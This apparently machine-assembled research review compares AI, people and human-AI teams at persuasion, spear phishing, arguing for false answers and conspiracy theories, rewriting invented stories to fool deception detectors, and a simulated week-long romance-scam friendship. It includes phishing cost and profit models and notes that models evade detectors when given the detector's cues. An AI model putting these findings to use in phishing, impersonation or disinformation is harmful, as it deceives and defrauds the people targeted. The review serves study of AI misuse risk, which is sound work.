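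Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested AI that had to write at human speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. Under the constraint, they averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, close to the debaters' figures. The constraint lowered AI's persuasiveness by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

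Only the length of single messages was matched, though, and the constrained AI had longer conversations, averaging 6.4 turns to the coached debaters' 4.7. Multiplying turns by message length gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the constrained AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the unconstrained AI. Per word, the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive than the constrained AI.

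Because the constraint also changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show whether AI would keep its advantage if its messages were long but took a minute and a half to arrive. Messages would be like that if a person read the model's drafts before sending them.

### Why the number of claims may matter

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think that AI wins by fitting more information into a conversation. Using an automated system, they counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unconstrained AI and about 12 from the constrained AI. They call this measure claim density, but it is a count per conversation. Based on the rough word totals above, the constrained AI made more claims per hundred words, about 3.4 compared with 1.9 for the unconstrained AI.

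Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone. When the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage over people. The estimated difference was 0.9 points in AI's favour, with an interval from 1.1 points in favour of humans to 3.0 points in favour of AI.

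Participants' ratings fit this explanation too. The constraint lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the constrained AI seemed more human. AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so emphatic language doesn't explain its lead.

This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody varied the number of claims at random, and persuaders who made more claims also wrote more. When the researchers analysed both measures together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. However, the AI was instructed to supply information, so the experiments don't show whether a model that told long, vivid stories would have done just as well. Human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's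 values or attentive listening in 71 per cent of conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So a person who checked an AI's claims before sending them would make the messages more honest, but perhaps not more persuasive.

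In a smaller experiment, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) gave GPT-4o and human persuaders the same list of arguments for moderate views on immigration, while a third group of participants just read the list. All three approaches reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. One would expect this if AI's usual advantage comes from having more arguments to offer.

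The human persuaders in that experiment were lay people offered a $1 bonus for success, so the fact that they tied with GPT-4o is not evidence that experts would match a newer model. Walter also had no untreated group in this comparison and excluded people who started in the middle of the scale. Some of the remaining participants would have moved towards the middle anyway when they answered again, so the true effects are probably smaller than 10 points.

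### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. They received replies from 2,782 people in the three policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the average effect on these people in points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Persuader | Immediately afterwards | Five to ten months later |
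|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but most of the change had faded. Only 14 per cent of AI's effect remained, compared with 36 to 42 per cent after a month in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' earlier experiments. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

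Any advantage of a team over AI would probably shrink in the same way. If a team moved people two points further than AI did and 14 per cent of that advantage lasted, the team would be about 0.3 points ahead months later. This fading may not matter to a campaign that contacts voters the day before an election, and it wouldn't matter to a scammer who wants a payment today.

### What a team might gain or lose

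None of the four experiments gave a person AI help during a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conditions. Any conclusion about human-AI teams from these results is therefore an inference.

If a canvasser read the model's suggestions and typed a shorter version, the messages would resemble the constrained AI's in length and speed. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one. An ordinary person, who would trail the unconstrained AI by 8.2 points when working alone, might therefore gain about four points from the model's help. That would be augmentation without synergy, since the model would do better by itself. A coached debater might gain nothing, having already matched the constrained AI.

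Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points in persuasion. If each doubling of claims adds the same amount, an editor who halves the number of claims loses about 2.6 points, and one who cuts a third of them loses about 1.5. The editor would have to make up that loss in another way, such as by adding an argument that suits the reader better. These rough estimates assume that the claims themselves persuade and that delay does no harm.

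A person who sends the whole draft keeps all its claims but adds little to them. Reading a 294-word reply at 240 words a minute takes more than a minute, so even a person who only approves messages would respond almost as slowly as the debaters did.

Synergy seems more likely if the person adds a sentence to an otherwise complete AI reply. The person might know that the other party's school is about to close, or notice that the other party disliked a joke. A person who intervenes only when the model is about to say something disastrous could also help without slowing most replies.

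The experiments may also have underestimated how persuasive people are without AI. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser can paste in prepared answers. The human persuaders in these experiments couldn't do that, or even start typing while they waited for a reply. A fair human-alone condition would allow prepared answers, which might reduce AI's advantage.

### People with live AI suggestions

The experiments that gave people AI suggestions during a conversation had aims other than persuasion. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person rewordings of their messages that were more polite or showed more understanding of the other side. That person could send a rewording, edit it, or keep the original message.

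People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The tone of the conversations improved, but opinions on gun control didn't change. The researchers had expected this because the suggestions preserved the content of each message and so added no new arguments. The experiment shows that many people will accept a model's wording during a disagreement, at least when it doesn't change the position they're expressing.

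*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that customer service at Alibaba became faster when agents could adopt, edit or ignore replies written by AI. According to Harvard, live suggestions helped agents respond 22 per cent faster in a year-long experiment with 138 agents. A similar improvement would cut the debaters' 95 seconds to about 75, still much slower than a model working alone.

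*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using AI in a bargaining game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. An AI "advisor" proposed moves that the player could change, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposal, and a "delegate" made the move itself. Players could decline the help on any turn.

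Unaided groups in an earlier experiment had achieved 54 per cent of the maximum possible gain. Access to the advisor added less than 1 percentage point, the coach about 3 and the delegate about 8. Even the delegate's result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Players nevertheless preferred the advisor, with 44 per cent choosing it for future games and 19 per cent choosing the delegate.

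Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", in which players changed or ignored good suggestions. Their figures fit better with players ignoring suggestions than changing them. The AI-assisted offers that other players accepted created almost as much value with the advisor as with the delegate (3.2 and 3.3 units). The larger difference was in offers people made without help, which created 2.7 units in the advisor games and 3.1 in the delegate games. The AI also used about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice. A persuader in a live chat would face the same problem. However, bargaining rewards finding a trade that suits both sides, while a persuader may not care whether the other person benefits.

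### Voice, sales and personal relationships

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI has the same lead outside the laboratory, and counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. Both mattered little in experiments that paid strangers to chat, so AI could outperform professionals in those experiments and still be worse than a good professional at persuasion as a whole.

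Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold in spoken conversation. If AI wins in text because it delivers more information, speech should reduce its lead. A listener can't take in 294 words at a glance, and people speak several times faster than the debaters' 34 words a minute. Rapport might also matter more in speech. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

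They also suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) offers some evidence on sales. On 20 websites, 11.26 per cent of visitors who engaged with an AI sales agent went on to buy or take a similar step, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who engaged with the sites' own staff. Each conversation with the AI cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with staff.

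Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation, although even this vendor's own trial found a draw. The comparison also covers only visitors who chose to chat, and those who chat with an AI may differ from those who chat with staff. Shoppers knew they were talking to an AI, unlike the participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments. In an older field experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum describes, chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers did, but purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent when customers learned beforehand that they were talking to a bot. If people still react this way, a person who presents the model's text could be valuable even without improving it.

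Personal relationships may matter even more. All the persuaders in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, but much everyday persuasion happens between friends, relatives and coworkers. Someone who sends a friend an AI-written argument could combine the model's supply of claims with the friend's trust, unless the long message sounds so unlike the sender that the friend becomes suspicious.

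## Phishing experiments

Most of the experiments so far measured opinions, ratings or small donations. Phishing experiments measure whether recipients click a link, usually in an ordinary inbox rather than a paid survey. The messages are also meant to deceive, so the experiments test abilities that honest persuasion doesn't need.

The drawback is that writing is only one step in an attack. The attacker also has to choose targets, research them, get the message delivered, and obtain a password or payment from people who click. A person could help at any of these steps without improving the writing, such as by noticing that the model has researched the wrong person. Most experiments end at the click, so they don't test the last step. The best experiments study spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its recipient.

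### Experts, automation and a team

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026; results first released in December 2024) tested phishing by people, by AI alone and by human-AI teams. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, who gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive emails described to them as targeted marketing. Each person was then randomly assigned to one of four groups.

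The control group received an ordinary phishing email, and the second group received one written by human experts. For the other two groups, an automated tool looked up public information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each of them an individual email. In one of these two groups, the human-AI team group, two of the researchers could correct the tool's research or the text before the email was sent. The links in all the emails led to a harmless survey.

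The published percentages imply the group sizes below. The intervals are 95 per cent Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human alone (experts) | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Team | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The experiment was large enough to detect the difference between the control email and the others, but too small to detect a realistic difference between the team and AI alone. AI alone beat the control by 42 percentage points, with an interval from about 17 to 61. The team led AI alone by 2 points, with an interval from 24 points behind to 27 points ahead. The team would have needed a click rate of nearly 90 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant lead. Confirming a true lead of 2 points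 would take roughly 10,000 recipients per group. The result is as compatible with AI being much better or much worse than human experts as it is with AI matching them, which is how it is often described.

The human-alone condition was also odd. The 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* explains that the experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, to suit everyone in their group. Their loosely tailored message was therefore compared with individually tailored ones. On the other hand, a formatting mistake turned much of the email into a link for 11 of the 24 recipients, and 8 of those 11 clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. That difference could easily be chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' 54 per cent is too high.

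Only 60 of the 101 participants were active after signing up, meaning they claimed their gift card or clicked. Some of the other 41 may never have opened the email, which would lower every group's click rate and shrink the differences between groups. Excluding inactive participants wouldn't solve the problem, because clicking counted as activity, so a more effective email would make more participants count as active.

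### What the people in the team changed

The team's reviewers had little to do. They corrected the tool's research for 8 per cent of the emails and the text of 48 per cent. Three-quarters of the text edits changed only one or a few words, and Heiding and colleagues concede that these edits might not have been necessary. When the tool had found the right person, the reviewers never saw a need to add information, and they never changed the emails' persuasive approach. The edits were so minor that the researchers pooled the team's emails with the fully automated ones for a later test of spam detection.

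The reviewers' edits were closer to proofreading than to the rewriting in Zhang and Gosline's advertising experiment, where professionals made ChatGPT's drafts worse. Proofreading is unlikely to make emails worse in that way, but it also can't improve them much. The tool's profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88 per cent of cases. Even if none of the emails based on the other 12 per cent got a click, correcting all of those profiles would have raised the AI's click rate by only about 7 percentage points. A larger gain would have required better emails to people the tool had already researched correctly, and the reviewers hardly attempted that.

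*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, shows how this role had shrunk. With 112 participants, it compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing messages credible and relevant. It also tested emails that GPT-4 wrote from a prompt shaped by those rules. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) gives the click rates as up to 44 per cent for GPT-4 alone and up to 79 per cent for the human-designed emails. The emails that combined GPT-4 with the rules got between 43 and 81 per cent, a range too wide to show whether they did better than the human-designed ones.

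By 2024, the standard instruction in the AI-alone condition included the same rules. The tool therefore applied the expertise that people had supplied in the 2023 team condition to every recipient without further help. The researchers tested and refined the instruction extensively before sending anything, so "AI alone" in the later experiment includes a good deal of human work. An amateur's first attempt with the same model might do worse.

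### Separating personalisation from authorship

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of the university's phishing awareness training. Given only an email address, their automated system searched the web for the person, summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. The models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and much weaker than the best commercial ones.

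For comparison, they sent two generic emails, a human-written template from earlier training exercises and one written by GPT-4o. A phishing researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same kind of public information and senders as the automated system.

Only people with public information online could receive a personalised email, and most of the generic emails went to people without such information. It is therefore fairer to compare the people who got personalised emails with the roughly 600 who had public information but were randomly chosen to get a generic email. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails.

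| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human template | 4.1% (79 of 1,918) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | 6.8% (18 of 264) |
| Personalised, AI alone | n/a | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |
| Personalised, human alone | n/a | 24.2% (24 of 99) |

The paper's main finding is that automated personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9 to 10.0 per cent. The total used to calculate the 10.0 per cent includes emails that never arrived. The increase was smaller among people who had public information about them, with the personalised emails getting about 2.1 times as many clicks as the human template and 1.5 times as many as GPT-4o's generic email. Compared with the two generic emails pooled, personalisation raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 7.

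The pattern suggests that the gain came from personalisation rather than from AI's way of writing. GPT-4o's generic email didn't clearly beat the human template across all recipients, as it should have if AI wrote more enticing emails than people. The template did 0.4 points better, with an interval from about 1 point worse to 1.6 points better. GPT-4o had no clear advantage even with some human help, since the researchers picked its email from three drafts.

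The personalised emails also differed from the generic ones in subject. The generic emails were about file sharing and a staff survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and other academic business. Some of the gain may come from those subjects, which a generic email could also use. The shared invitation in Heiding and colleagues' experiment got a 54 per cent click rate without any individual research, which suggests that a well-chosen subject can be very effective by itself.

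The researcher's rate in the table was 24.2 per cent (interval 17 to 34 per cent), more than double the AI's. The researcher had only seven minutes per person, five for research and two for writing. But this was one writer with expertise in phishing, so the result is a poor estimate for attackers in general and probably too high for most of them.

This result and the tie between experts and AI in the smaller experiment could easily both be right, because Czybik and colleagues used a weaker AI and a human who tailored every email, and both differences favour the human. An expert who had tailored each email in the smaller experiment might have beaten Claude, and a better model might have caught up with the researcher in the larger one. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles than their local models. The best models of late 2026 are far more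 capable than any of these, so the human lead of 14 points shouldn't be read as a current estimate.

The experiment had no human-AI team condition, but one result suggests that a person might have been better than the AI at picking the fact that mattered. The AI's emails got clicks from about 12 per cent of people with short or medium-length profiles, but only 6 per cent of those with the longest. When the system had more information, it tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject, so its emails contained fewer specific facts. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are warier of unexpected emails, though the results for the generic emails showed no clear sign of that.

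The click rates are probably lower than they would be elsewhere, because the university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise. But it also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which attackers can't count on. When the researchers tested the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. Language models may do better. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment, and GPT-4o flagged 15 per cent. A filter with Claude's detection rate would stop the team's emails as well as the AI's, despite the team's small edits.

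### Text messages and personal details

In September 2026, several news outlets reported on research from Brigham Young University. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* says that AI-written messages fooled people 28 per cent of the time and human-written ones 21 per cent. These figures come from a 25-person pilot study, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), whose published version appeared on 1 August 2026. The research began about three years before the news coverage and used GPT-4, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026).

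Each of the 25 participants received 12 printed text messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would click. GPT-4 had a 7-point advantage, but the interval runs from 3 points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's, so the study doesn't show that either was better. KSL also reports that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80 per cent of cases, but in the paper GPT-4 did better for 12 participants and tied for 6, which is 72 per cent. By the same measure, the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 for 52 per cent of participants.

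The students were novices with about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, which weakened the human side. But the researchers also favored the students by discarding about a third of their messages as incomplete or unusable, while drawing GPT-4's messages at random from its output. The study did not test human-AI teams or measure clicks.

Whether participants said they would click depended more on a message's subject than on its author. They said they would click on 38 per cent of the messages about their jobs, 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent of those about something they had posted online. This agrees with the university experiment, where a suitable pretext seemed to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

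*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, looked at how much personal detail helps a phishing email. In the study, 180 American workers judged emails written by GPT-4o at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace alone to a coworker and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a participant would say they'd open the link rose by 28 per cent, so the odds at the top level were about twice those at the bottom. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so these figures are weak evidence of how people respond to real emails.

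Their written explanations are more useful for thinking about teams. Details that fitted someone's role and routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details, or a request through an unusual channel, gave it away. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails they considered better personalised (a correlation of −0.49). A reviewer who knows the workplace could catch mistakes in the details or channel that an outsider would probably miss. Heiding and colleagues' reviewers were outsiders to most of their recipients' lives, so the experiment didn't test this advantage.

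Comparisons and statistics published by security companies deserve less weight. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by Barracuda Networks that attributes 66 per cent of data breaches to spear phishing, although spear phishing makes up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails. Barracuda sells protection against such emails. The figures also don't show how much of the damage is due to the personal details in the emails, because attackers may take more trouble over valuable targets at every step.

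### What a message costs

Even if a human-AI team gets more clicks, the gain may not justify the human time it takes. The table combines each experiment's figures with the average American wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use. Click rates differ between the two experiments for many reasons, so only the comparisons within each one are meaningful.

| Experiment | Condition | Human time per email | Cost per email | Cost per click |
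|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | AI alone | None | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Team | 2 min 41 s | $1.59 | $2.83 |
| Czybik and colleagues | AI alone | None | $0.03 | $0.29 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Human alone | 7 min | $4.03 | $16.63 |

The researcher in the university experiment got more than twice the AI's click rate but paid over 50 times as much per click. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to replicate their tool's work by hand, so the human-AI team saved 92 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that saving came from the AI doing the work, and human involvement took up the remaining 8 per cent of the time.

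They also estimate the hourly profit from phishing:

profit per hour = (p × q × m − c) / t − w

Here p is the click rate, q the share of clicks that lead to a payment, m the payment, c the computing and sending cost per email, t the hours of human time per email, and w the hourly wage the attacker gives up. The estimate uses $136 for m and, because data on fraud is lacking, takes q from legitimate online marketing, where the median is 2.35 per cent. On these assumptions and at American wages, AI alone makes $65.70 an hour, the team makes $7.40 and the experts lose $31.10.

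The ranking of AI alone above the team is reliable, but the other figures are less reliable than they look. The team's $7.40 an hour appears to be an average of the hourly profit of individual emails, which gives too much weight to the quickest ones. Dividing the average profit per email by the average time in the same analysis, 4 minutes 24 seconds, gives a loss of about $11 an hour. The experts' result is too low because the model counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient, although they wrote one email for the whole group. Dividing the 30 minutes among the 24 recipients gives 75 seconds each and a profit of about $48 an hour. One good email to a fairly uniform group can therefore be nearly as profitable as full automation, though it wouldn't work for a large and varied list of targets.

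Automation also has a start-up cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours, or $16,120, to develop. They calculate that a low-wage attacker would need about 9,900 targets to recover that cost at the median value of q. AI agents can now do much of that programming, so the number of targets needed is probably far lower today.

Under the same model, if the team's 2-point lead is real, it would produce about one extra payment for every 2,000 emails at the median q. Reviewing that many emails costs roughly $3,000 at American wages, or about $200 at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, so a human reviewer would be worth hiring only if each successful fraud brought in more than that. An attacker sending thousands of emails to gain $136 from each successful fraud would do better without a reviewer. But in an attack like the 2016 one on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary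 Clinton's presidential campaign, even a few days of human work cost almost nothing compared with what the attacker stood to gain.

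## Experiments on lies and false claims

The main lie in a phishing email is about who sent it, and the reader only has to believe it until they click. With other lies, the reader has to believe something false about the world or the writer's life, sometimes for weeks. AI mostly keeps its advantage when it argues for false claims, even though the conversation experiments suggest that it persuades by supplying many facts. But nearly all the experiments on false claims test people or AI separately, and only a few involve anything like a team.

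### Arguing for wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer. A later experiment tested DeepSeek v3 without human persuaders, so the researchers compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the two types of question that both quizzes included.

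The table shows how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer.

| Persuader | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human, shared question types | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek v3, shared question types | 91.9% | 34.7% |

Claude beat the human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, while DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued for wrong ones. AI doesn't necessarily have a special talent for lying, because most people choose the right answer anyway, which leaves little room for a lead when the persuader is truthful. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, but the two leads are much closer when measured in odds, at 36 and 54 per cent.

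People who took the quiz alone got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong, so the human persuaders' lies raised the error rate by about 8 percentage points, and Claude's raised it by about 15. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no particular expertise, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude was lying. After quiz takers caught one of its lies, they chose its answer 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Catching a human's lie made almost no difference. Claude's early advantage could therefore be less useful for deceiving the same person repeatedly, at least if that person can catch some of the lies.

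Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much being able to check a language model's answers affects whether it persuades people. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a model. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. When nobody told them the answers, the model that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent. People who can't check what they are told, such as an online friend's account of their life, may go on believing a liar indefinitely.

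Liu and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded people by sounding certain. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and in a statistical analysis these words accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, and in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did and was still much more persuasive. Claude also wrote five times as much as the human persuaders, but the analysis couldn't establish that length explained its lead either.

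### Conspiracy theories and false tweets

People had little reason to care about most of the quiz answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

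| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The models promoted these theories about as well as they debunked them, unless they had to be accurate. Very large shifts were more common with debunking, though. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

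Models that made more false claims weren't more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, though the margins of error overlap. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because it refused to promote the theory, or argued against it, in 15 per cent of conversations. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

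When the AI in the experiment corrected its own false claims afterwards, people believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. The AI was also much less effective at making people want to post about the theory than at convincing them of it. However, the correction came immediately, which seldom happens outside an experiment. All the participants started out undecided, and a committed sceptic would probably be harder to persuade.

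An older experiment with GPT-3 found a much smaller difference between AI and people. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Readers believed 11 per cent of GPT-3's false tweets and 8 per cent of those by Twitter users. GPT-3's advantage was larger with accurate tweets. Readers believed 84 per cent of GPT-3's and 72 per cent of the users'. The users hadn't written their tweets to compete with GPT-3, and the researchers had discarded the GPT-3 tweets that didn't follow their instructions.

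### When a model rewrites a person's lie

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) comes closest to testing a human-AI team. Some people described something that had recently happened to them, and others read short summaries of these events and wrote accounts as if they had been there. An AI model then rewrote 262 of the invented accounts to make them seem true.

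The writer's original invented story is the human-alone condition. The rewritten story is the team condition, in which the model produces the final version. The experiment had no AI-alone condition, in which a model would have invented the story from the summary, so it can show augmentation but not synergy.

Readers rated the stories from 0 to 10 for either truthfulness or detail. Rating detail is a simple way to catch liars, who tend to give less of it.

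| What readers rated | Version of the invented stories | True stories | Invented stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Original | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Truthfulness | Rewritten by GPT-4-turbo | 5.88 | 6.34 |
| Detail | Original | 6.73 | 6.23 |
| Detail | Rewritten by GPT-4o to seem detailed | 6.87 | 6.93 |

Readers who judged truthfulness directly couldn't tell the original lies from true stories, so the liars needed little help. After the model rewrote them, the lies seemed more truthful than the true stories, but the gap had moved by only a third of a point, which by a rough calculation could be chance. The model made a clearer difference with readers who rated detail. They could identify the original lies to some extent, but not the rewritten ones, even though those were much shorter than the true stories. AI may therefore help liars most against readers who pay attention to detail.

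However, a model rewrote only the lies. If honest people also had a model polish their stories, true stories might regain their advantage, or readers might stop treating detail as a sign of honesty.

Automated lie detectors gave a similar result. A simple rewrite reduced the accuracy of a detector based on a language model from 78 to 71 per cent and didn't affect a cruder one that looked at which words a story contained. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the words the cruder detector relied on and its score for each story, that detector's accuracy fell from 64 to 51 per cent, no better than chance. Those rewrites didn't fool human readers who rated detail. Rewrites worked well only when the model had information about who or what would judge them. In this experiment the researchers supplied that information, in an instruction that anyone could reuse.

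Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, could rewrite such stories to change a detector's verdict. Both had up to ten attempts per story and saw the verdict after each one. Llama 3.3 got 91 per cent of the invented stories past the detector, and people got 53 per cent past it.

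When asked to make a true story look invented, people succeeded 52 per cent of the time and Llama 4 per cent. People apparently have a better sense of what lies sound like, while Llama made almost everything sound truer. Even when Llama was asked only to paraphrase, with no mention of lying, 35 per cent of the invented stories passed as true. Llama's weakness at making true stories look invented doesn't limit its use to a liar, who only needs lies to look true.

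Nobody in the experiment worked with Llama, but such a team could beat Llama alone by at most 9 points, since Llama got all but 9 per cent of the lies past the detector. If people took over those remaining lies and succeeded with half of them, as they did overall, the team would reach about 95 per cent, a gain of around 5 points. The gain would be smaller if the same stories are hard for both people and Llama. The experiment also used only one detector, and no human readers judged whether the rewritten stories sounded true.

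### A week of friendly messages

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied sustained deception by simulating the trust-building stage of a romance scam, though with platonic conversations. For seven days, 22 people messaged two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that paused before replying and made small typing mistakes.

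On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants did so when the AI asked, and four when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it well over half of their messages, and one said it was "almost addictive".

The difference in installation rates, 46% versus 18%, is weaker evidence than it looks. Every participant had both partners, so the p-value depends on how many people installed both apps, and it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners also had far less practice than a working scammer. The result is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week than that it would beat a professional scammer.

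Real scammers already use models to draft and polish messages, but this experiment had no condition in which a person did so. Its conversations suggest that a human supervisor would have had little to fix. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants readily accepted an excuse about being forgetful. Consistency may matter less in a friendly chat than in a police interview, where the other person is looking for contradictions.

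### Fake reviews

Readers of fake product reviews can't question the writer, and they were poor at spotting fakes long before chatbots. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), three judges read a mixture of genuine reviews and fakes written by people, and one judge labelled fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews deceptive.

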